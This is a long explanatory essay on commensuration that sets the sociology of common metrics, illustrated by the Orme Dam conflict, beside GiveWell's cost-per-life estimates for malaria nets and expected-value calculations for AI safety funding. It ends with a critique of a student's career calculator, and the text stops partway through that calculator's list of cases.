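# Commensuration: putting AI risk and global health on a common scale

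## What is commensuration, and why do sociologists study it?

Commensuration is the comparison of different things by means of a common metric. A donor with a million dollars may ask whether the money would do more good spent on bed nets against malaria or on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Anyone who answers with a ratio has commensurated the two. Suppose, to use invented round figures, that nets avert one death for every $5,000, so the million saves 200 lives, and that a million dollars of AI safety work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. Multiplying that change in probability by the eight billion people alive gives 800 expected lives saved, four times as many as nets. If the guess is one in a hundred million instead, AI safety work saves 80 expected lives, and nets save two and a half times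 as many.

This form of the question is most common in effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010. Its members try to use evidence and explicit estimates to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by two former hedge fund analysts, supplies many of the figures for global health. Its staff estimate how much a charity spends for each death it averts and recommend a short list of charities, including one that distributes malaria nets.

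Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds both global health and AI safety, so its staff have to compare the two whenever they set budgets.

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The main worries are that very capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended, or that people will use such systems to do enormous harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely either is.

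No published study seems to have examined the comparison of bed nets with AI safety as a case of commensuration. Sociologists have studied commensuration in work on dams, law schools and censuses, so applying their findings to this comparison is an inference.

### Turning kinds into amounts

The definition comes from *Commensuration as a Social Process*, by the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998). They argued that people commensurate in even the most routine decisions, and that commensuration is a crucial means of rationalisation, the spread of calculation and impersonal procedure through social life. Yet sociologists had given it little thought. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021), José Ossandón's interview with Wendy Espeland and her collaborator Michael Sauder, Espeland recalls that when she began, most sociologists who cared about quantification wanted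 to do it better, and few thought of studying it. She found her colleagues mainly in accounting, science studies and the history of science.

Commensuration is easy to confuse with related operations such as classification and measurement. Classification means deciding what belongs in a category, such as which deaths are malaria deaths, and it has to happen before anyone can count them. Measurement means finding a magnitude with an instrument marked in standard units. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) point out in *What's New with Numbers?* that measurement depends on classification, because people must first agree on what they are measuring. Such agreements can have large consequences. The United States apportions political representation by census, which raised the question of whether, and how far, an enslaved person counted.

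Commensuration compares unlike things by expressing them in one unit. Counting deaths in villages with and without bed nets is measurement, and expressing the result in the same unit as a reduction in extinction risk is commensuration. When the unit is money, commensuration is called pricing. Espeland (1994), in *Legally Mediated Identity*, names price and utility as two common metrics. Expected lives saved can also serve as a common metric, without putting an explicit price on a life. A later article by Espeland and a co-author, *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), also distinguishes numbers that only mark, such as bus numbers, which identify buses but have no meaningful sum.

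The distinctions between quantification, classification and commensuration are less firm than their definitions suggest. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, Berman and Hirschman (2018) reviewed eight books on the subject and still had to ask what separates the three. They judged the field to be "a genre, not a subfield". The ambiguity matters little for bed nets and AI safety, since measuring both in one unit is commensuration under any definition.

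A common metric turns a difference of kind into a difference of amount. A drowned cemetery and a drier city are different sorts of thing, but once both are scored on the same scale, one is simply bigger. According to Espeland, a decision-maker who uses such a metric must accept that enough of one dimension of value can make up for a loss in another, that all value is relative and so nothing is priceless, and that the conversion loses nothing that matters to the choice. The metric makes comparisons brief, and advocates of these methods hold that it also makes them clear and rigorous.

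Mennicken and Espeland write that commensuration varies in its formality, abstraction, aggregation and political work. A family that weighs a larger flat against a longer commute does it roughly and in private. *U.S. News & World Report* does it with a formula. In the interview with Ossandón, Espeland notes that the magazine applied the same formula to every law school, including schools whose mission was public service.

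Some figures, such as indices and ratios, combine other figures. The accounting scholar Michael Power calls these measures of measures. They are used far from the people who made them, and they look more precise than the underlying counts may justify. Mennicken and Espeland cite Morten Jerven's work on African development statistics, where error-ridden totals influence who gets scarce resources. The ratio between nets and AI safety is also a measure of measures, because it combines a field estimate for nets with a guess about probability for AI safety.

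Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a mode of power. Part of this power is that some people choose the categories and weights, and others live with the result. Law school deans told Espeland and Sauder that it was galling to see everything their schools did reduced to one number, but many still managed their schools by it. This is an example of reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because others measure them. Espeland also has in mind a less visible power, exercised before any bargaining begins. Whoever designs the metric decides what sort of party can have an interest, for instance an owner with a price or a group with a ranked list of preferences.

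Calling something incommensurable is a way of resisting commensuration. Espeland and Stevens see the claim as both cognitive and political, because it rules out a way of thinking about the thing and also keeps the thing out of bargaining. Philosophers dispute whether values are ever incommensurable, while sociologists have mostly asked what people accomplish by saying they are.

### Orme Dam

The Bureau of Reclamation, the US Interior Department's dam-building agency, spent more than forty years planning a dam at the confluence of the Salt and Verde rivers in central Arizona. In *Waters Resist*, Cooper dates the proposal to 1947. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a small, mainly Yavapai community had lived since 1903 on a fragment of its ancestral land. Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on the bureau's investigation. She draws on that experience,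 on archives, and on interviews and fieldwork in the agency and on the reservation.

The bureau's reports did not mention the Yavapai for the first thirty years. That changed because of the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, which requires federal agencies to compare the effects of a major project with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The bureau was slow to take the law seriously, and its 1972 impact statement on the wider water scheme still left the Yavapai out. In 1976 outside consultants considered them and reasoned that a people who had survived earlier removals would probably survive this one. The bureau later withdrew that statement, and in 1978 it began its largest and most expensive study yet.

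A group of newer employees chose to put the effects on a single scale, though the act did not require it. They were planners, sociologists and biologists in an agency that engineers had dominated since 1902. Espeland's book on the case, *The Struggle for Water*, follows this group along with the older engineers committed to the dam and the Yavapai who opposed it.

The newcomers had respectable motives. In the past, the bureau had often dropped information that was hard to quantify or that told against building, and a common framework would force it back in. They also hoped to turn stormy public meetings into a usable record of what people preferred, and to have something they could defend in court. (The historian Theodore Porter argues that officials reach for quantitative rigour when others suspect them of bias, and the bureau was under plenty of suspicion.)

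The economists on the study expressed effects as prices in a cost-benefit analysis. An assessment of public values converted people's preferences into numbers using trade-offs. The social analysts rated and weighted every social effect, then added up the scores for each plan in what they called a Social Well-Being Account. That account combined the forced removal of the Yavapai with flood reduction and the removal of a small number of non-Indian residents.

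Most Yavapai did not think of their land as having any exchange value. They spoke of "participating with the land" and believed that being Yavapai meant having this relationship with the particular land where their ancestors had lived and were buried. "The land is our mother," a teenager said. "You don't sell your mother." A lawyer with the Native American Rights Fund put the government's tentative offer at $33 million. Some officials and politicians thought the Yavapai's refusal to discuss a price was a bargaining tactic.

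Espeland explains the refusal with the philosopher Joseph Raz's term "constitutive incommensurables." Friendship is an example. Believing that friends are not for sale is part of being a friend, so someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum is not a friend. If the Yavapai valued land in this way, a higher figure would not have fixed the cost-benefit table, because any figure contradicted the value it was meant to express.

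The planners also scored each plan by its future consequences, which left history out of the comparison. In February 1875 the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles across winter mountains to another reservation, and many died on the way. When Theodore Roosevelt later created the Fort McDowell reservation, he promised in the order that nobody would force them off their land again. These facts were central for the Yavapai, but the past is the same whichever plan is chosen, so it adds the same amount to every plan's score and doesn't affect the differences between them.

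Espeland extends the argument to broken promises and fairness, where it seems weaker. A plan that breaks a promise differs from one that keeps it, so a planner could add a line for promises or weight each effect by who bears it. She concedes something like this for history, which the bureau could in theory have represented by a higher price on the land. The 1981 social assessment even cited Yavapai history to justify the large weight it gave to the land's significance for them. She answers that such a number is almost uninterpretable. Nobody who reads it can recover the march or the promise from it. This objection is to what the method communicates, so it holds even if a careful analyst gets the weights right.

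The Yavapai cooperated with the study because a boycott looked too risky, but they also campaigned outside it. In September 1981 nearly a hundred of them, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles to the state capitol over three days, in heat of up to 110°F (43°C). They named the walk after the march of 1875. At the end they gave the governor a message on a bark scroll, which they chose because bureaucrats would find it hard to file away. The same year the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, rejected Orme Dam and chose a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere.

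The evidence does not establish that the refusal to commensurate decided the outcome. Espeland says that explaining the outcome is not her main interest. She also notes that without the act's demand for alternatives, the compromise plan would not have existed and the bureau would surely have built the dam. The same law encouraged planners to look for a common metric and first brought the Yavapai into the documents.

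Espeland's evidence is stronger on a narrower point, that the conventional picture of politics fits the Yavapai badly. Dobbin, who reviewed the book, describes this picture as its target. In it, interchangeable actors all weigh costs and benefits in the same way, so the Yavapai were holding out for more money. That explanation doesn't fit well with what Espeland heard on the reservation, or with what happened afterwards, when the community made the victory part of its own history and marked it each year with a pow-wow.

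### Three questions for any set of numbers

Mennicken and Espeland, reviewing about twenty years of research, warn against a single theory of quantification. They instead ask the same three questions about each setting: what problem or uncertainty the numbers address, how the numbers affect power, and what they lead people to notice or overlook.

Uncertainty is often the most technical of these. Governments calculate because they need to know how many people there are, what things are worth and what to expect. But Mennicken and Espeland also cite the historian William Deringer, who found that calculation flourished in eighteenth-century Britain largely as a weapon in party argument, for instance over the national debt after the South Sea Bubble of 1720. The planners at Orme Dam needed numbers for both purposes, since they did not know how to add up the effects and the public did not trust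 the agency. A ratio between nets and AI safety can plausibly serve both too, by helping a donor who does not know what a dollar buys in either field and by giving an advocate of one field an argument for moving money out of the other.

Commensuration also involves power, because every count follows a political judgement about what to count, a point Mennicken and Espeland take from the sociologist Nikolas Rose. People can also use numbers to challenge the powerful. Protesters turned a statistic about the top 1% of the wealth distribution into a rallying cry, and British activists founded the Radical Statistics Group in 1975 to expose the misuse of official figures. But people can only argue with a number if they can see how it was made and have the skill to follow. In the donor's case, a donor who receives only the final ratio can't question the choice of lives as the unit or the figure of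 one in ten million that someone supplied.

A number can change the thing it describes by making it visible. When Alfred Kinsey reported in 1948 that about 10% of the white American men in his surveys had been more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years, the figure helped people to see a minority that could organise politically. At Orme Dam, the Yavapai removal appeared as a weighted entry in an account, but the decision documents left out the promise behind the reservation. The scale of expected lives saved very likely also makes some things visible and leaves others out. It counts people who would die in a catastrophe that may never happen, and whom no charity could name, but unless someone adds another term, it omits whatever a malaria programme does for a village besides preventing deaths.

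## How did lives saved per dollar become the yardstick in global health?

The health side of the comparison began at the World Bank, which was putting more money into health in poor countries in the early 1990s. Its staff wanted to know which packages of treatment would do the most good. They could not judge this from death counts, since a disease can ruin decades of someone's life without killing them. In 1992 the bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, recounts that Chris Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) carried it out with over 100 scientists and estimated the toll of more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions. According to *Metric partnerships*, a social-science account of the study, their new metric supplied "punchy,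 useable language" for justifying investment in health.

### A unit for lost health

The metric was the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

To find the years of life lost, analysts take each death, count how many more years a person of that age could expect to live, and add up the results. *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* describes the calculation for years lived with disability, which multiplies the number of new cases by how long the condition lasts and by a disability weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (as bad as death). A later version of this calculation multiplies the number of people who have the condition at a given time by the same weight.

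The death of a five-year-old with 75 years of life expectancy left counts as 75 DALYs. Living with clubfoot in both feet for 50 years, at a disability weight of 0.237, counts as about 12. On this scale, preventing the death does about as much good as correcting six cases of clubfoot.

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, openly presented the DALY as resting on value judgements about four social choices: how long a life to expect, how to value years lived at different ages, how to compare disability with death, and how to value the future against the present. Critics objected to several of his answers and to how much the study relied on modelling where data were missing.

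The first version gave extra weight to years lived in early adulthood, with a peak at around 25. *The Burden of Tick-Borne Encephalitis in Disability-Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Slovenia* gives productivity as the main rationale for this weighting. The first version also discounted future years at 3%, so a healthy year ten years away counted 26% less than one now. Discounting alone would reduce the 75 years in the example to about 30. At the same rate, a year of life a century from now is worth about 5% of one today, which has little effect on estimates for nets but a large effect on estimates that include future generations. The Global Burden of Disease researchers dropped both adjustments in their 2010 study to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Counting every year equally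 is also a social choice, though it is easier to explain.

Disability weights are still used, but Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, note that they now come from surveys of the general public instead of from experts. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, from the 2015 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, used surveys in nine countries and an open internet survey, and found no systematic variation by education or income. It says a global average would still be used for worldwide comparisons even if communities turned out to differ. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a replication in four European countries, notes that the significance of this apparent agreement is disputed. One reason for caution is that ranking conditions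 by severity is easier than comparing them with death, which requires a separate set of survey questions.

In 2008 GiveWell declined to adopt a single definition of value such as the DALY and said it preferred to leave the major judgements to donors. It later adopted a "lives saved equivalent", and then its current scale, which has its own unit and weights.

### A net campaign in Ituri

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys malaria nets and monitors their distribution. The grant was for a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An earlier grant had paid for the 4.4 million nets, and this one covered shipping, training, household registration and delivery. The calculation below comes from GiveWell (2026).

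Reaching one child under five costs $24, so the grant accounts for about 400,000 children. (The $24 includes both the net and its delivery, although this grant paid only for delivery. The model credits each dollar with its share of the whole campaign.) Of those children, 24% would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 300,000 who gain protection. The nets protect them for 1.5 years on average. Without nets, malaria would kill 1.1% of them a year, and the campaign cuts those deaths by half:

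300,000 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

Dividing the grant by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per child's death averted.

GiveWell next converts deaths averted into units of value. It assigns 116 units to averting a young child's death from malaria, and compares the units each dollar buys with a benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar. The children's lives alone come to nine times the benchmark (about ten with the rounded inputs used here). Those lives make up 63% of the benefits in the model. Deaths averted among older people account for 17%, and higher incomes later in life for children who escape malaria account for about 21%. Adding these brings the multiple to roughly 14. GiveWell then adds 53% for other benefits and downsides, takes off 25% for problems specific to the grantee, and takes off about 5% for the way other funders respond. The result is 16 times the benchmark, or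 "16x", at a cost of $3,700 per life saved.

That final cost is close to the earlier $3,800 largely by coincidence. It appears to include deaths averted at older ages, which lowers the cost per life, and the deductions then raise it again.

GiveWell also publishes a range for each main input, running from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the multiple that would follow at each end:

| Input | Best guess | Range | Resulting multiple |
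|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21x to 13x |
| Children who would have had nets anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18x to 14x |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11x to 21x |
| Yearly malaria deaths among under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6x to 25x |
| Cut in those deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13x to 19x |
| Grantee-level adjustment | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11x to 21x |

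Baseline mortality matters most and is hard to observe. Few deaths in rural Congo have a certified cause. For its largest grant, $276 million in May 2026 for nets across the country, GiveWell averaged three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) and got 8.4%. *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria, then adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, which brings malaria's share to 56%. Malaria was therefore only a contributing cause in more than a third of the malaria deaths in the model. GiveWell says the 56% could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. It cites tissue samples from 294 dead children in Sierra Leone, where malaria played a part in 43% of the deaths. That supports the claim that malaria is a major killer, but 43% is about a quarter below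 GiveWell's figure.

Experts have disagreed by more than this. Mathers reports that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths worldwide in 2010, while the WHO estimated 655,000. Most of the gap was in estimated deaths above the age of five.

The evidence for the effect of nets is stronger, because researchers have run trials. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* starts from a 2018 systematic review and estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell staff also used a 2023–24 Congolese household survey to compare children born in the year after a province's net campaign with children born just before it, and found 16% lower mortality in the later group. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* give a confidence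 interval from 2.8 percentage points lower to 0.3 points higher, so this comparison alone does not rule out the possibility that the nets had no effect. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gave stronger evidence (p = 0.021). The model implied a fall of at most about 14%, which is roughly consistent with the survey result.

GiveWell has to adjust trial results for conditions in Ituri. Armed conflict there makes it hard to monitor where nets go, so GiveWell raised its deduction for biased monitoring from 10% to 15%. An outside group had advised giving the province low priority, mainly because surveys put its net use in the bottom fifth of Congolese provinces. GiveWell's staff doubted that use was so low, because they suspected the surveyors had arrived just before or during the last campaign, when old nets were torn and new ones had not reached everyone. They still cut their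 estimate of net use by 15%, to 62%. The size of that cut was a judgement, and someone else could reasonably have made it larger.

The deduction for other funders depends on a guess about what would have happened without the grant, because GiveWell's money may replace money that someone else would have spent on the same nets. GiveWell calls this problem "funging". After the United States cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell's staff thought another funder had only a 5% chance of stepping in, and they reduced this deduction from 15% to 5%. The problem is much larger for the national grant. That money helps to buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. GiveWell expects it to spend the same sum with the grant,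 but on delivery alone.

Cost-effectiveness also varies by place. In *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, which covers a December 2024 grant for four countries, GiveWell's estimates of yearly malaria mortality among young children range from 0.26% in Zambia to 1.11% in Ituri, and the multiples range from 9x to 19x.

### Who set the exchange rates?

GiveWell's unit of value is doubling one person's consumption for one year. Its benchmark is the value of giving a dollar in cash to someone living on $2.15 a day, counting only the effect on that person's consumption. That dollar produces 0.003 units, so one unit costs about $330.

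Before November 2025, GiveWell expressed its results as multiples of "cash", meaning the cash transfers of the charity GiveDirectly. New research then led it to estimate that those transfers do three to four times as much good as it had thought. GiveWell (2026), in its guide to its cost-effectiveness models, explains that it kept the benchmark's old value but stopped defining it by GiveDirectly's transfers, so that past and present multiples would stay comparable. By GiveWell's current estimates, a net campaign at 16x is therefore four or five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme, rather than sixteen times, as the older wording would have suggested.

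GiveWell converts every other outcome to this scale using what it calls moral weights. GiveWell (2025) values averting the death of a newborn at 84 units, of a child aged five to nine at 134, of a forty-year-old at 86, and of someone over 80 at 12. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3 units. Averting a five-year-old's death therefore counts as much as doubling consumption for 134 people for a year. In a plain DALY count, a newborn's death is a greater loss than a five-year-old's because more years of life are lost. GiveWell values averting the newborn's death much less, which brings back a form of age weighting, though by a different method from Murray's.

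These weights have changed a lot. In early 2019 they reflected the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who gave 48 units to a child's life and 85 to an adult's. Some staff had thought about grief, personhood, or what adults earn for their families. But few of them knew much about the lives of the people concerned, and staff turnover could change the weights from one year to the next.

GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people in poor communities. After testing more than ten methods in rural Kenya, IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people between May and September 2019. The interviews took place in Migori and Kilifi counties in Kenya, and in Jirapa and Karaga districts in Ghana (IDinsight, *Save a life or receive cash?*, 2019).

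One set of questions used a standard method in economics, the value of a statistical life, which infers the value of averting a death from what people would pay for small cuts in risk. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and a vaccine or medicine that would lower this to 15. Respondents would pay about $204 on average to protect a child under five, and about $169 for someone older. Dividing these amounts by the 5-in-1,000 cut in risk gives roughly $41,000 and $34,000 per life.

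In the other set, people chose between two programmes for their community. One saved six young children and gave $1,000 to each of five families. The other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to a larger number of families, which interviewers kept raising. At some point 54% of respondents switched to the programme with more cash, while 38% never did, even at $10 million, and 8% chose it every time. This method put the value of a young child's life at about $91,000.

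GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converts the answers into its own units:

| Source | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Community choices | 318 | 167 |

There are reasons to doubt these estimates. Only about a third of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, and IDinsight based its willingness-to-pay results on the 62% who showed a basic grasp of the arithmetic. In a pilot, people would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. The value per life therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk the interviewer describes, and a larger risk would have produced a much lower figure. Some of the community choices even implied that people over 40 had negative value. Still, both methods valued lives more highly against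 income than the staff had, and young children more highly than older people, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Several of the 38% said that life is sacred and cannot be compared with cash, which is close to what the Yavapai said about their land. An average needs a number from everybody, so refusals to trade were counted as very high dollar values, and they raised this average steeply.

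GiveWell settled on 100 units for a child and 100 for an adult, below all four of the survey's figures. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages. It built its current curve of values by age from their answers (60%), years of life lost (30%) and the weights of one staff member near the median (10%). The survey in Ghana and Kenya therefore had the most influence on how GiveWell weighs lives against income, while donors had the most on how it weighs lives of different ages. GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory and ad hoc. It roughly estimates that doubling the value of income would lift a programme that mainly raises incomes from 6x to 12x and a life-saving programme from 10x to 12x, closing the gap between them.

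IDinsight tried again in 2025, with pilots in Kenya and in Uttar Pradesh, India. Its researchers gave people time to think, asked them to explain the questions back, and tried rewarding honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made answers more consistent, and that the Kenyan results broadly matched those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. Nearly everyone refused to trade off cash against a young woman's access to family planning. These results make it less likely that the 2019 refusals were mere confusion, but they can't separate moral conviction from unwillingness to engage with the exercise. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says that GiveWell is preparing to collect more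 data. The 2019 exchange rate between lives and income remains in use.

### What a life costs now

GiveWell expects the $276 million grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Its best guess for that grant is 16x, the same as for Ituri, where averting a death costs $3,700. The same multiple can go with different costs per death because it also includes income and weights deaths by age.

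The middle half of GiveWell's estimates for the national grant runs from 5.4x to 20.8x. If the mix of benefits stayed the same, that range would correspond to between $3,200 and $12,200 per life saved. GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally and uses them mainly to compare grants.

The annual totals provide a rough check. *GiveWell's 2025 Metrics and Impact* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes it funded to save 86,000 lives, which works out to about $5,000 per life. The $427 million includes family planning, income programmes and research, but the 86,000 comes only from grants whose main aim was to reduce deaths, so the $5,000 figure overstates those grants' cost per life.

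It is also an average, but a donor needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next life that additional money would save. Funders who take the best opportunities first leave the more expensive ones for later. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that commitments of this size lower the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants. Expecting more money, GiveWell (2026) had already lowered the minimum multiple at which it will fund a programme from 8x to 6x. A net campaign at that minimum, with the same mix of benefits as the national grant, would cost about $11,000 per life saved. At that cost, a million dollars would save about 90 lives instead of about 240.

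## How is AI risk turned into expected lives saved?

Trials and household surveys let GiveWell check parts of its estimate for nets. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so people who want to put AI safety on the same scale multiply a few estimates together. Nearly all of their calculations are versions of one formula:

expected lives saved per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × relative reduction × people at stake) ÷ cost

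The probability is the chance that AI kills everyone, or does something comparably bad, if nobody makes the extra effort. The relative reduction is the share of that chance that the effort removes. It expresses tractability, or how much a given amount of money or work reduces a problem.

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would remove 1% of that chance. The risk falls from 1% to 0.99%, and with eight billion people alive the sum is:

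0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives

Each costs $1,250, less than a third of the $4,100 that GiveWell expects to spend per death averted in its largest net grant.

A panel of forecasters with strong track records put the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If the billion dollars removes only 0.1% of that risk, it saves about 30,400 expected lives at about $33,000 each, eight times the cost of saving a life with nets. This result differs from the previous one by a factor of 26, mostly because the relative reduction fell tenfold, while the risk fell by a factor of 2.6.

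At $4,100 per life, AI safety breaks even with malaria nets if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. A comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site), gives a break-even figure of $234 billion per percentage point, which corresponds to 7.8 billion people and $3,000 per life. The break-even figure is $328 billion with eight billion people and $4,100 per life. It rises to $880 billion at about $11,000 per life, which is what saving a life would cost at GiveWell's new minimum multiple. AI safety can therefore look better merely because the good opportunities in malaria have run out.

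### The evidence for each factor

People estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from surveys and forecasts. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) report that experts put it between 1% and 10%. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5%. They trust this survey more than surveys of people who work on existential risk, because people who chose that work are likely to think the risk is high. A later survey of 2,778 AI researchers had the same median and a mean of about 9%.

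These answers often concern existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. One calculation on the forum used an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) within our lifetimes, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of extinction. Anyone who leaves out the last probability gets 4%, and then counts eight billion deaths in scenarios where most people might survive.

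There are no measurements of the relative reduction. The usual substitute is an assumption about diminishing returns, in which every doubling of all the research done so far removes a fixed share of the risk. If that share is r and the effort so far is E, a further effort x removes

r × log₂(1 + x/E)

of the risk. With r at 5%, a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk if the field has spent $6.7 billion in its whole history, and 0.1% if it has spent $72 billion. Two people can therefore agree on how well research works and still disagree tenfold about what the next billion buys, because they count past spending differently. One might include the safety teams inside AI companies, for example, and the other might leave them out.

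The 5% figure has little support. In a 2022 forum discussion, a commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of effort, and described what would follow if one doubling brought a reduction of 5% to 10%. The range was illustrative and not based on data. Four years later, the builder of a widely adjustable calculator could find no other basis for the same number.

The reduction could also be negative. Some critics think past safety research made AI systems easier to sell and so sped up their development. The formula can include this possibility. For example, a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10% average out to a cut of 8%. But the 90% is another guess, and at 50% the expected benefit is zero.

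The number of people alive is well known. It is less clear that a life means the same thing on both sides of the comparison. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate that counts only people now living, starts from 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average. A two-year-old saved from malaria might gain 58. In the $1,250 example, AI safety is 3.3 times as cost-effective as nets per life, but only about 1.8 times per year of life. (The 32.5 is a little low, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. On the other hand, a catastrophe decades away would cost people now alive fewer years than one tomorrow.)

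Budgets are easy to find, but the formula requires the cost of the next reduction in risk, after allowing for what other funders would have done. GiveWell has the same problem with nets, but it can study how other funders behave from one campaign to the next. Claire Zabel, who has worked at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, explained why this is harder for AI in the September 2025 discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*. By her account, one study that GiveWell uses took eight years from start to publication, and most of the AI safety field is younger than that. A line of technical research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value in an election. A project could therefore stop mattering before a careful estimate of its value was ready.

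### A career in GiveWell dollars

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that converts one new AI safety researcher's career into an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities. The student was choosing between that career and founding a company to give the profits away. The student meant the default inputs to be sceptical, and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for much of the arithmetic and for finding sources.

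| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Reduction per doubling of research | 5% | The 2022 forum comment |
| Research done in the career | 1.7 researcher-years | 3.6 working years, adjusted for inexperience |
| Research done by the whole field | About 15,000 researcher-years | The student's estimate |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | Judgement |
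| People at stake | 90 billion | Births per generation and assumed risks |
| Cost per life saved by health charities | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The career is short because it starts at graduation in May 2029 and ends when AGI arrives, by default around 2033. After that, in the student's view, AI will have either solved the problem or killed everyone. Norwegian data on academic output suggested that a beginner produces 0.3 times as much as an average researcher in the first two years and 0.7 times as much in the next two, so the 3.6-year career comes to 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7 researcher-years. The same method would give a value of zero if AGI arrived before graduation.

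The 90 billion is mostly people not yet born. With 3.3 billion births per generation, and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future births is 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. The student gave an AI catastrophe a 50% chance of being permanent, which halves this to about 82 billion. Adding the eight billion people alive today brings the total to about 90 billion.

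The counterfactual share is the part of the work that nobody else would have done. The student's evidence was that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. That seems to suggest a smaller share rather than a larger one, because if applicants are multiplying faster than posts, it should be easier to find someone else for the job.

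Multiplying the stated inputs together gives:

log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) × 5% × 0.75% × 30% × 90 billion ≈ 1,660 lives

At $4,000 per life, the career is worth about $6.6 million. The student reported $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives, and rounding cannot explain the difference. A reduction of 10% per doubling would give $13.2 million, so the spreadsheet may have used a higher value than the 5% in the accompanying text. Another result suggests the same. The student reported that lowering the reduction to 3% would cut the career's value from $5.1 million a year to $1 million, but starting from 5% it should fall only to about $3.1 million.

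The calculator also marks down donations to health charities, because AI might change what they achieve. The student considered three cases:

- AGI arrives and goes well (28.5%). It soon ends malaria and extreme poverty, so the child would probably have lived anyway, and the donation keeps 10% of its value.
- AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe (0.2%). The child dies about two years later, and the donation keeps 3%.
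- AGI does not arrive in the period (71.3%). The donation keeps its full value.

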